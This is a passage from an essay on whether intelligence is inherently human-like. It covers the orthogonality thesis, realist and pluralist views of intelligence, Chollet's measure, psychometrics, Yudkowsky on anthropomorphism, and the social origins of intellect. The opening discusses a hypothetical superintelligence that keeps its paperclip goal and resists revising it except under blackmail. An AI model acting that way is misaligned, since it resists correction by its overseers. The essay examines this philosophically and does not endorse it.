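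General intelligence includes thinking about ethics. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is one of those domains. So a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could presumably see that it is wrong to kill everybody to make them, and might then change that goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He starts from Müller and Cannon's list of four possibilities: the machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, able but not inclined to, reflect on them without revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. Häggström rules out inability to reflect because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever we can.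 He also rules out failure to act on revised goals because, in AI research, a machine's goal is what it acts to achieve.

Häggström thinks that a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips would sometimes reflect on that goal, though how often may depend on its design. He expects it to revise a final goal very rarely. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, the machine needs a standard, and until its goal changes, its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps the goal it has.

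Häggström's exception involves blackmail. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips. Since even this decision serves its original goal, Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

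Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who accept the standard argument readily suppose that it will think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but never that it will think killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and exclude the second.

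Häggström answers that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. He says that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing humans has negative utility is also false, and a very intelligent machine will not accept it.

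This answer is weak because it relies on giving the moral words a meaning that suits the machine. Häggström gives a better answer, using the claim that killing all humans breaks the Ten Commandments. The machine can understand this claim, agree with it and still carry on, because its goal concerns Go, not the Ten Commandments. People do the same when they know what a religion forbids but do it anyway. Ethical knowledge changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent is already disposed to act on it.

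Häggström accepts that his reasoning would fail if three contested claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but gives the combination some probability. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is one of the points in dispute.

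Häggström is less convincing about people. We often reconsider what we want from life, which he attributes to confusion about our own goals that a superintelligent machine would not share. But this could equally be evidence that general intelligence tends to come with changing goals, since humans are the only species that clearly has general intelligence, and our goals change. With only one example, we can't tell which interpretation is right.

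Müller and Cannon are therefore right that the definitions differ, and an author who switches between them within an argument makes a mistake. But the premises are consistent when stated carefully. Unless all three moral claims hold, a machine could have every human ability, including the ability to reason about ethics, and keep a goal that no decent person would share. How likely such a machine is depends on how people build it, and we can't infer that from either definition of intelligence.

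### One capacity or many?

To predict that machines will be more intelligent than people, we have to assume that we can compare them on a common scale. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this assumption part of intelligence realism. Realists believe that intelligence is a single universal capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's measure as an example of this view. Pluralists believe that there are many separate capacities, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that ranking different species or machines is therefore impossible or meaningless.

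Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate pluralism with the desert ant, which lives in terrain with hardly any landmarks. The ant keeps track of how far it has travelled and in which directions, then calculates the route home. This would work badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and an animal does better to remember landmarks. Each method is best in its own setting, so the pluralist concludes that there is no universally best method.

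Realists answer that the ant and the forest animal solve the same abstract problem, planning a good path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they carry out the solution. Pluralists reply that the "problem" exists only for an outside observer who describes the ant in terms of human purposes. Oldenburg and colleagues make this point by saying that ants just follow chemical gradients that happened to work. That is true of many ants but doesn't match their own account of the desert ant. The pluralist reply doesn't depend on this detail, since a pluralist could say the same about an ant that adds up distances.

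The example shows that no single method of navigation is best everywhere, but a realist about intelligence can accept that. On Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that could tell a desert from a forest and navigate accordingly would score higher than either specialist. The pluralist's stronger argument is that somebody has to choose how much weight the measure gives each environment, and a desert ant outranks a forest animal if deserts get enough weight.

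Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a serious drawback. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists talk instead about properties such as how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to other agents. That is workable, but it means giving up the question of what intelligence is.

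Ordinary usage offers a middle way. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres. Nobody calls an individual pigeon intelligent for this, or a person intelligent for learning to walk, because evolution gave the skill to almost every member of the species. Pothos and Widdows allow for intelligence at the level of the species, but we normally praise an individual for working something out for itself. Neither the ant nor Deep Blue does well by that standard, since evolution built the ant and programmers built Deep Blue. Something without any human traits could still meet the standard if it were able to learn.

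Realists and pluralists disagree about ranking intelligence, but neither position requires an intelligent thing to have human traits. An octopus, for example, does much of its neural processing in its arms. A pluralist who calls it intelligent on its own terms relies, if anything, less on the human standard than a realist who tries to place it on a scale.

### Definitions that start from people

Some researchers deliberately define intelligence in relation to people. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to the prior knowledge that people bring to a task. If one learner masters a game after five examples and another needs five million, they may end up equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can build it in beforehand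 or produce it through enormous amounts of practice.

Universal intelligence is relative to a reference machine, which the mathematics doesn't specify. Chollet in effect makes that choice by taking human knowledge as the starting point. This makes a test possible and gives everybody the same baseline, but a being with different innate knowledge could look slow on the test even if it learns well. Under Chollet's definition, we should measure intelligence from a human starting point, but an intelligent system doesn't have to be human-like inside.

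*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) objects that Chollet's formalism resembles Legg and Hutter's and is subjective for the same reason. Both treat intelligence as a property of software, but what a program achieves also depends on the hardware that runs it and on its surroundings, including whoever decides whether it has succeeded. The paper calls this mistake computational dualism. Descartes thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland, and in the paper's view AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

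The objection matters whenever anybody tests a model, because other software has to connect the model to the test. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent with the software that the testers use for every model, and the same model scores 95 per cent with software that its developer designed. The 35-point gap cannot come from an improvement in the model. The lower figure is the right one for comparing models. The higher one may be used to show what a machine can now do, but it describes the model and the software together.

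Chollet designed his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Oldenburg and colleagues count it as a realist test because it rests on the assumption that a single score can measure intelligence as a whole. A realist will see rising scores on such a test as progress along a general scale, whereas a pluralist may conclude only that developers have become good at the benchmark. Oldenburg and colleagues quote the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

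In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and others proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. Their definition is more closely tied to people because it builds on a psychometric theory of human abilities. Psychometricians try to explain why some people score higher on tests than others. Pothos and Widdows trace the field's main ideas. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed one general factor that affects performance on every task, along with abilities specific to each. In 1938 Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities, including verbal fluency and perceptual speed. Later theorists, such as John Carroll, reconciled the two theories by arranging abilities in a hierarchy, with general ones above specific ones. Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability,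 which draws on what they already know. Fluid ability declines with age, while crystallised ability grows.

A definition built on such a theory has the practical advantage that it at least lists the abilities researchers have in mind. Dietrich and colleagues complained that researchers define intelligence by pointing at people. In people, psychometric scores also predict important outcomes, such as success at school and at work.

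But these theories are based on differences between people, which limits how far they apply to anything else. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree would not show up in those differences, however much intelligence it takes. Abilities that go together in people may also occur separately in machines. A person with an excellent memory for facts usually has some common sense too, but we cannot assume this of a database. Pothos and Widdows themselves find little in the psychometric literature about what distinguishes human intelligence from that of animals or machines. They note that machines already exceed us in most of the processing characteristics it discusses, such as speed and memory.

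A psychometric definition of intelligence is a sensible way to ask whether a machine has human-level ability, in the sense that it could do the range of things people do. Employers, for instance, have good reason to ask this. But a system with an uneven profile of abilities may still be intelligent, and an intelligent system need not have a profile like ours.

### Minds and intelligence

In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Roko raised a different objection, that some minds, including Roko's own, are not optimisation processes. Another commenter, Shane, preferred to say that not every optimisation process deserves the name "mind", and hoped that Roko's mind did try to steer the future towards what Roko preferred.

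Roko agreed, but distinguished an agent that sometimes brings about what it prefers from one that always acts to maximise a fixed numerical score over states of the world. Roko thought only the first description fits every intelligent agent. As a counterexample to the second, Roko offered a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever, never settling in a preferred state. Shane suggested a score that is highest when A and B alternate. Roko answered that if we can score whole histories rather than states, every agent trivially maximises something. Another commenter pointed out that scoring histories is standard practice, since even pleasure takes time.

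It is reasonable to have preferences about histories, but a preference we infer from whatever a system did explains nothing, as Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky already implied. In a reply that is evidently his, Yudkowsky gives up the strict claim anyway, saying that not all minds are good optimisers and that not everything inside a mind works by optimisation.

In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) goes further and argues that optimisation cannot produce cognition. But Ibias uses "optimisation" to mean training that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, which is only one way to build an optimisation process in Yudkowsky's sense. Ibias tries to prove that such training must destroy old skills whenever it adds new ones, but the proof wrongly assumes that different internal numbers always give different outputs. If a program adds two of its numbers, 1 and 3 give the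 same result as 2 and 2.

Roko's objection is sound if it is about minds. People daydream, get songs stuck in their heads and laugh at jokes, and much of this doesn't appear to be aimed at any outcome. An account of the human mind purely as optimisation would leave out most of what it is like to be a person. But a definition of intelligence doesn't have to cover everything in a mind. We can ask how well somebody solves problems without asking what they find funny, and a person who stopped enjoying music would lose part of their mental life without obviously becoming less intelligent.

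The division is less clean in practice, because traits that don't look like problem-solving may contribute to it. Curiosity leads people to learn things that turn out to be useful years later, and ambition kept Kasparov at the board. A copy of human intelligence without those traits might do very little. Deep Blue could play chess without them because its programmers had given it a substitute. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so Deep Blue's success doesn't show whether substitutes would work for everything that people use their minds for.

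## Does our evolved ability to understand people help us understand other minds?

People have an evolved ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels, which psychologists call theory of mind. In the 2015 exchange, the respondent only sketched the argument that this ability need not help us understand intelligence in the abstract. Yudkowsky had made this argument at much greater length several years earlier, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and in two essays on the Read the Sequences site, *Humans in Funny Suits* and *Sympathetic Minds*.

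### The argument in steps

Taken together, the three texts argue as follows:

1. The only complex minds that our ancestors had to predict in detail were human.
2. A brain is too complicated for anyone to predict by working out what its parts will do. We predict other people by using our own minds as the model: we put ourselves in their place and see what we would feel and do.
3. This works only in so far as the other mind is similar to ours.
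4. Human minds are similar to one another, because sexual reproduction keeps complex mental machinery the same across a species.
5. Nothing guarantees that an AI will be similar to us.
6. So imagining ourselves in an AI's place is not a reliable way to predict it, unless we have separate evidence that it is similar.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that humans are specialised for mind-reading. In the handbook chapter *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life*, Schroeder describes a comparison of two-year-old children with adult chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the apes at physical tasks, such as opening a box with a tool, but much better at tasks like guessing what somebody was planning to do.

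Yudkowsky (2006) illustrates how mind-reading goes wrong with the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. He doubts the artists reasoned that all minds must find women attractive. He thinks it more likely that the artist found the woman attractive, took this to be a fact about her, and never considered how she would look to the alien. The probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the covers never showed men carrying off giant insects.

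Yudkowsky also imagines the artist defending the picture by arguing that an advanced alien might notice that human skin is softer than a shell and re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. But an alien that likes shells has no reason to want that change, just as Häggström's paperclip maker has no reason to start valuing ecosystems. The artist is still attributing a human preference to the alien, this time a preference about which tastes to have.

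The covers are weak evidence about how people reason, since an artist may just have known what sold magazines. An experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996), which Yudkowsky describes, is better evidence. Participants firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. But after reading stories about God, such as one in which he saved people from drowning, they retold the stories as if God were in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. This group also treated Uncomp much like a person, though less so than the first group had treated God. Part of the effect may come from the story form, since a narrative has to describe one event after another. Still, it seems that people can sincerely believe a machine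 is unlike a human and still picture it as one.

One reason may be that explanations in human terms feel simpler than they are. Yudkowsky (2006) compares two explanations of lightning: an angry god, Thor, and Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. Thor takes a few words to describe and the equations take much longer to explain, but a program that simulated Thor would have to include a working mind, so the equations are far simpler when measured by program length, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. We don't notice Thor's complexity because our brains already let us understand anger.

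### Why people are alike

Evolutionary psychologists call the similarity of human minds the psychic unity of humankind. Yudkowsky supports this idea with a calculation. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Then only (1/2)¹⁰ of the population, or 1 in 1,024, has all ten. A gene that is useful only in combination with the other nine will almost never help its carriers, so selection can't favour it. Even if 90 per cent of the population had each gene, only about 35 per cent would have all ten.

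Complex machinery therefore has to evolve in stages. A gene that depends on another gene becomes useful enough to spread only after the other has become almost universal. By the time the machinery is complete, nearly every member of the species has it. Simpler differences can remain, so one robin may have smoother feathers than another even though both have wings.

Yudkowsky made the same case in a 2008 post, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. One LessWrong reader later judged it "more wrong than right", and another objected to the claim that human brains are nearly identical, since the brains of embryos and children differ greatly from those of adults. These criticisms have some force, because the calculation applies only to machinery that needs many genes at once. It does not rule out differences that depend on a few genes or on learning. It even allows a species to have two complex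 designs, such as male and female, provided that nearly everyone carries the genes for both and something simple selects between them.

However, the argument about AI depends very little on this. The reader who thought the post mostly wrong added that its moral would hold even if the strongest claims about differences of sex, race and culture were true, because human minds would still be a small part of the range of possible minds. That seems right. Shared ancestry helps explain why we guess right about other people as often as we do, and a machine does not share it.

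Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the range of possible minds. He pictures a map of them on which all humans fit into one tiny circle, and writes that this enormous space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". But we can't infer from the size of the space which minds engineers will build, and they might build only minds close to our own. A safer conclusion is that claims of similarity need evidence.

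### Triangles with bad tempers

People readily use human terms even for things that have no mind. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. They asked the first group, 34 undergraduate women, only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a woman.

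Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, so this group's answers don't show what viewers do unprompted. But the students agreed strikingly often. All but one used words such as "aggressive", "bad-tempered" or "bully" for the large triangle, and half said the triangles were two men fighting over the disc.

Much of this agreement probably came from the film. Heider and Simmel themselves summarised it as a fight between the triangles that the large one wins, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. If they made the film to tell that story, the students had understood it correctly. Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to 44 other students, which is a more interesting test. All but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner escaping from an executioner,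 and another about parents quarrelling over a child. But the experimenters asked this group what kind of "person" each shape was, which must have encouraged such answers.

Later research confirms the basic finding. In *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, 66 people watched videos from a new set of 32 and described them in writing. They used social terms for the shapes without prompting, though some did so much more than others. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features affect whether something looks social, and that this effect varies between people but is stable for each person.

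The experiments are good evidence that people find human terms easy to use, but not that they take them literally. "The triangle chases the disc" is the easiest way to say what happens on the screen, so the students could have used such terms without believing that a triangle could be angry.

### What makes people anthropomorphise?

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three factors largely determine how much people anthropomorphise, one of which is the knowledge that comes to mind. We know more about ourselves and other people than about any other kind of agent, so we use that knowledge when something reminds us of a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) applies the theory to robots and lists a human-like shape, voice and gestures among the features that bring this knowledge to mind.

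The other two factors are motives. People want to understand and predict the things around them, so they should anthropomorphise more when something is unpredictable and matters to them. They also want company, so lonely people should anthropomorphise more.

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether the motive to understand and predict increases anthropomorphism, and reported that it does. *Social Cognition Unbound*, a summary of the research, is fairly cautious about the theory as a whole, concluding that its three factors "appear to account for a significant amount of variability".

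If the theory is right, an impression that a machine has a human-like mind is weak evidence that it has one. The impression comes partly from the observer's own two motives. When a lonely person feels that a chatbot cares about them, the feeling may be partly due to their loneliness, which is not evidence about the chatbot. The machine's human-like speech also contributes, but it would produce the same impression whatever was going on inside the machine.

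The evolutionary argument makes the less certain assumption that people anthropomorphise with the same ability they use to understand one another. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me* reports that when people in an experiment considered objects, they used the parts of the brain that people use to infer what others are thinking. But one brain area can have several functions. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour* tested whether anthropomorphism is wholly or partly the same process as theory of mind, and concluded that the two may overlap at some level but remain separate.

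### Simulation or theory?

Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how mind-reading works. Simulation theorists think that we use our own minds as a model, imagining ourselves in the other person's situation. Their opponents think that we apply general knowledge about minds, such as the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

Yudkowsky takes a strong simulationist position in *Sympathetic Minds*. He argues that somebody who studied brains from scratch, as one might study gravity or a car, would not live long enough to think of good hypotheses. We can instead use our own brain as the hypothesis, by making it behave like the brain we want to predict. To predict someone who is angry, we use our own machinery for anger without having to know how it works. He also mentions mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal does something and when it sees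 another do the same. Their existence fits his view but doesn't show that our predictions come from them.

People's mistakes give simulation some support. If we understand others by starting from our own minds, we would tend to forget that they don't know what we know. In an experiment that Schroeder describes, a participant looked at a display of boxes, some of which a "director" could not see into. The director asked for the smallest truck. The smallest one was in a box only the participant could see into, so the director must have meant the second smallest. On trials like this, 51 per cent of children and 21 per cent of adults reached for the wrong object. In related experiments, adults made this kind of mistake more often when they had other things to keep in mind.

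But the mistakes also fit the rival theory, if people start by assuming that others know what they know and correct this only with effort. Most adults chose the right truck. And some predictions can hardly come from simulation. A person with normal vision can predict that a colour-blind friend will confuse two wires, without being able to see the wires as the friend does.

It is more likely that people do both. Schroeder lists three processes: projecting from one's own mind, applying stereotypes and drawing inferences from behaviour. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, also describes several processes, from simulation to more abstract inference. In another experiment in Schroeder's chapter, people listened to an interview with a woman in serious need. Those told to imagine her feelings and those told to imagine themselves in her position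 both felt more empathy than people told to stay detached. But those who imagined themselves in her position felt more personal distress, which suggests that the two kinds of imagining are different ways of thinking about someone.

Yudkowsky probably goes too far in treating simulation as our only way to understand another mind. In *Humans in Funny Suits* he points out that we cannot see as an alien from a universe with four spatial dimensions would, because we cannot rewire our visual cortex. But we can still calculate facts about four-dimensional space without picturing it. For example, a four-dimensional cube with sides of one metre measures exactly two metres between opposite corners. Similarly, we might learn to predict a mind that we couldn't imagine having.

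This weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. Whichever theory is right, our first guesses about an AI will tend to assume it is like a person, because most of our general knowledge about minds is knowledge about people. But if we can also reason from general knowledge, we can correct those guesses as we learn more about the machine.

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI would not need empathy to predict us. It could build a separate model of a person, perhaps using quite different algorithms, without putting itself in that person's place. If so, a machine's skill at predicting people is not good evidence that it resembles them.

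### Dogs, chess programs and natural selection

One objection is that mind-reading already works on things that aren't human. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method called the intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it will act on them sensibly. Chess computers were one of his main examples. Someone who knows nothing about the program can assume that it is trying to win and expect it to take an undefended queen. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that the mental apparatus we use on people works reasonably well on cats, dogs and chess computers because it already allows for others being different from us. Another replied that our guesses get cruder the less the other agent resembles us.

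They are both right, but the intentional stance relies on very little human psychology when applied to chess computers. To predict that the computer will take the queen, its opponent needs to know its goal, the position on the board and roughly how well it plays, but doesn't need to assume that it is proud, bored or afraid of losing. This is close to Yudkowsky's own test for optimisation, which is whether knowing a system's goals helps to predict what will happen. So the intentional stance gives us a reason to use words like "want" and "believe" in a thin sense, but not words like "resent" and "enjoy".

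We may predict cats and dogs well partly because they are mammals like us and share some of our motives. Our ancestors also had to anticipate what the animals they hunted would do. Yudkowsky discounts this because catching an animal in a net doesn't require a detailed model of its mind.

We can misunderstand even a process that does optimise something, such as natural selection. According to Yudkowsky, early biologists tried to predict evolution by asking what they would do in its place. This produced a lot of nonsense, which biologists began to clear away systematically only in the late 1960s. Genes for limiting breeding when food is scarce, for instance, usually lose out to genes that leave more offspring, even if the restraint would be good for the group. Someone who expects animals to evolve this restraint because a sensible manager would impose it wrongly assumes that evolution has a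 manager's goal and foresight.

### Can an ability outgrow its origin?

An ability can be useful for things it didn't evolve to do. Children can learn long division, even though our distant ancestors didn't need it to survive. Similarly, an ability that evolved for predicting people might also work on machines.

This is a good objection to anyone who says that mind-reading can't work on an AI, but the respondent claimed only that there is no reason to expect it to. We trust long division because we can multiply 337 by 14 and get 4,718 again, not because of how our brains evolved. Intuitions about an unfamiliar machine need a similar check. For example, someone could write down what they expect the machine to do and count how often they are right. If human terms do well on such a test, we shouldn't give them up for that machine just because of how we came to be good at using them.

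Language models raise a more direct objection because, unlike an alien on a magazine cover, which shares no history with us, they learn largely from text that people wrote. Yudkowsky was writing about every AI that could exist, and he thought two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. That may be true of AIs in general without being true of machines that all learn from human writing.

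The evolutionary argument allows for exceptions where there is separate evidence that a mind is similar to ours. Training on human text is such evidence, though it is much stronger for some kinds of similarity than for others. Pretraining directly rewards a model for producing the words a person would have written, so we should expect its output to be human-like, but it doesn't directly reward human-like concepts, inner processes or motives. These might develop because they help to predict text, but researchers have to examine the models to find out.

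### Does thinking work the way it feels?

The other commenter in the 2015 exchange wanted to use our knowledge of ourselves differently. They called optimisation the "outer view" of intelligence, asked what intelligence is on the inside, and thought that how it feels might be a clue. Their example was Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the missing pattern in a set from several options. Solving a hard one felt to them like taking the drawing apart and rebuilding it as a model that predicts the missing piece. They compared the mind to a machine shop that dismantles ideas to understand them, and wondered whether IQ was the size of the shop's door.

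In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people are often wrong about their own mental processes. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements by relying on a plausible theory about what would cause them, rather than by observing the actual cause.

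The commenter's report may be more reliable than the shoppers' explanations. A hard puzzle takes long enough that the solver can describe some of the steps while working on it, whereas the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made. For this reason, Newell and Simon had people think aloud when they compared human problem-solving with their program.

A report of how thinking feels can also suggest a hypothesis to test. Lovett and Forbus (2017), in *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, built a program that solves Raven's puzzles in much the way the commenter described. It lines up the parts of two images to find what they share and how they differ, and can then compare those differences with one another. If two images don't line up, the program describes them in a new way and tries again. Lovett and Forbus report that it performs as well as adults.

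The puzzles in Raven's intelligence test can be solved by more than one method. *Taking a Look (Literally!) at the Raven's Intelligence Test* presents two algorithms that use visual representations, whereas earlier programs turned the puzzles into statements. It also cites brain imaging which suggests that autistic people may rely more on visual areas when they take the test. One such puzzle discussed on LessWrong could be solved using the rule that a feature appears in the third picture if it appears in exactly one of the first two, or by noticing that features tended to form rectangles across the whole grid.

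So the commenter may well have accurately described how some people solve these puzzles, which is a useful clue to human thought. But we can't learn from this description how a machine with the same score solves them, or what the methods have in common that makes them all intelligent.

### What should replace human terms?

The respondent wanted more precise terms, and MIRI chose the language of optimisation. The evolutionary argument removes one reason for trusting human terms, that they come to us so easily, but it doesn't show that optimisation is the right replacement. The same doubt applies to some of the language of optimisation. We first learned to use "goal" and "preference" about people, and Heider and Simmel's students attributed goals to cardboard shapes as readily as tempers. Somebody who calls a neural network an optimiser could also be mistakenly attributing human traits to it,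 in more technical language.

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky suggests relying on well-understood designs. Civil engineers can't say whether an arbitrary structure would carry 30 tons, but they can build a bridge that they know will. Similarly, nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers can use designs they understand to make chips that multiply reliably. This approach requires an understanding of the particular machine, but not human terms or a general theory of optimisation.

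The advice is hard to follow with a language model, because no engineer chose the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Until researchers understand those numbers better, descriptions of the model in human terms and in optimisation terms are both hypotheses, which we can judge by their predictions. For example, if a model "wants" to finish a task, it should look for another way when somebody blocks the usual one.

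## Is abstract reasoning itself a product of social life?

Intelligence may have evolved because our ancestors had to deal with one another. If so, abstract intelligence and our talent for social life may not be different things, though the respondent in the 2015 exchange treated them that way. Logic and mathematics would then be late uses of an ability that is mainly for dealing with people, and a machine without social skills might lack the core of intelligence. This is probably the best evolutionary argument for treating intelligence as a human category.

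### Crusoe and Man Friday

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) noted that apes can reason creatively in laboratories, but he knew of no wild ape that used this ability to the full on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains of central Africa had little to do but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use tools, for instance to fish termites out of a mound, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying others. Natural selection doesn't usually maintain an ability that an animal has no use for, so Humphrey asked what apes use their creative reasoning for.

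Humphrey's answer was that apes need their intelligence to deal with other apes. He gives the example of Robinson Crusoe, whose problems on his island were practical until Man Friday arrived and, in Humphrey's view, made life difficult. A termite mound stays much the same while an ape works on it, but a rival reacts. A social animal therefore has to consider what it might do, how the rival might respond, and what it could do next, which Humphrey compares to chess. He also describes a ratchet. Termite mounds don't become harder to fish as apes get cleverer, but if the cleverest members of a group have the most offspring, everyone in the next generation faces cleverer rivals and needs to be cleverer still.

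Later researchers developed this idea in two directions. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis emphasises the benefits of political strategy, such as forming alliances and deceiving rivals. The social brain hypothesis, which the psychologist Robin Dunbar proposed in 1992, emphasises the work of holding a group together. As Shultz and Dunbar (2022) explain in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, members of a large group compete for food and want to travel and rest at different times, so the group tends to break up unless they manage these conflicts.

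Humphrey's argument supports the human-like view less than it seems to. The main ability he describes is planning against an opponent who reacts, and Deep Blue could do that by searching through moves and replies. He even suggests testing a subject's social skill with a machine partner programmed to respond to what the subject does. Such problems are hard because they change as one works on them, and a problem can change in this way without involving anybody's feelings. Humphrey does think that sympathy, the tendency to make another's goals partly one's own, shapes social thinking, but he describes it as a constraint on that thinking rather than the source of its power.

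He also thinks that social intelligence misleads us about other things. A gambler who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing is treating the roulette wheel like somebody who will eventually give in. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people who had to discover a mathematical rule typically tried to substitute one of their own, and one protested that "Rules are relative". Humphrey sees some value in this way of thinking, since a gardener and a plant adjust to each other much as two people do, and he suspects that agriculture and chemistry may have begun this way. But he says that science advanced largely because people disciplined themselves not to think like this. So although Humphrey believes that human intellect is social in origin, he agrees with the respondent that social habits of thought are often a poor guide to things that aren't people.

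### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If people are cleverer than apes because of social life, small children should be ahead of apes in social skills before they are ahead in anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 physical and social tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, following somebody's gaze and working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

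The results below are percentages of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children beat the chimpanzees only on the social tasks. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues therefore favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special social skills for learning from their group and exchanging knowledge with it.

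However, much of the social gap comes from one task, social learning, which had only three trials. In each trial, the participant watched somebody solve a problem and then tried it. Without this task, the children's average lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. That is still a large lead, but the drop suggests that children's greatest advantage is in copying, which is only part of what people mean by social understanding.

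Results also varied among the physical tasks. In the stick task, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, against 23 per cent of the children. The children were better at the three tasks that required a judgement about causes before acting, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's mental states as a special case. That would reverse the human-like view, because social cognition would be one application of a more abstract ability. They still think it plausible that our ancestors first understood hidden causes in other minds and only later in physical things. The scores measure only present abilities, so they can't settle which understanding evolved first.

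People designed and ran all the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether an ape's partner was a human or one of its own species. The apes were also bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects.

Dogs are a problem for the view that these results show social skill to be the core of intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues mention research in which dogs did worse than chimpanzees at physical tasks but better at social ones. Breeding for life with humans doesn't seem to have made dogs better at reasoning about objects.

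The experiment better supports a claim about how each person learns to reason. At two and a half, the children were no better with quantities than the apes, but many of them will later learn algebra from other people. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Moll and Tomasello (2007) similarly argue that regular cooperation with others leads children to construct uniquely powerful ways of representing things. This is plausible, but children's brains also mature as they grow up, so we can't attribute the whole difference between a toddler and an adult to culture.

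### Fruit or company?

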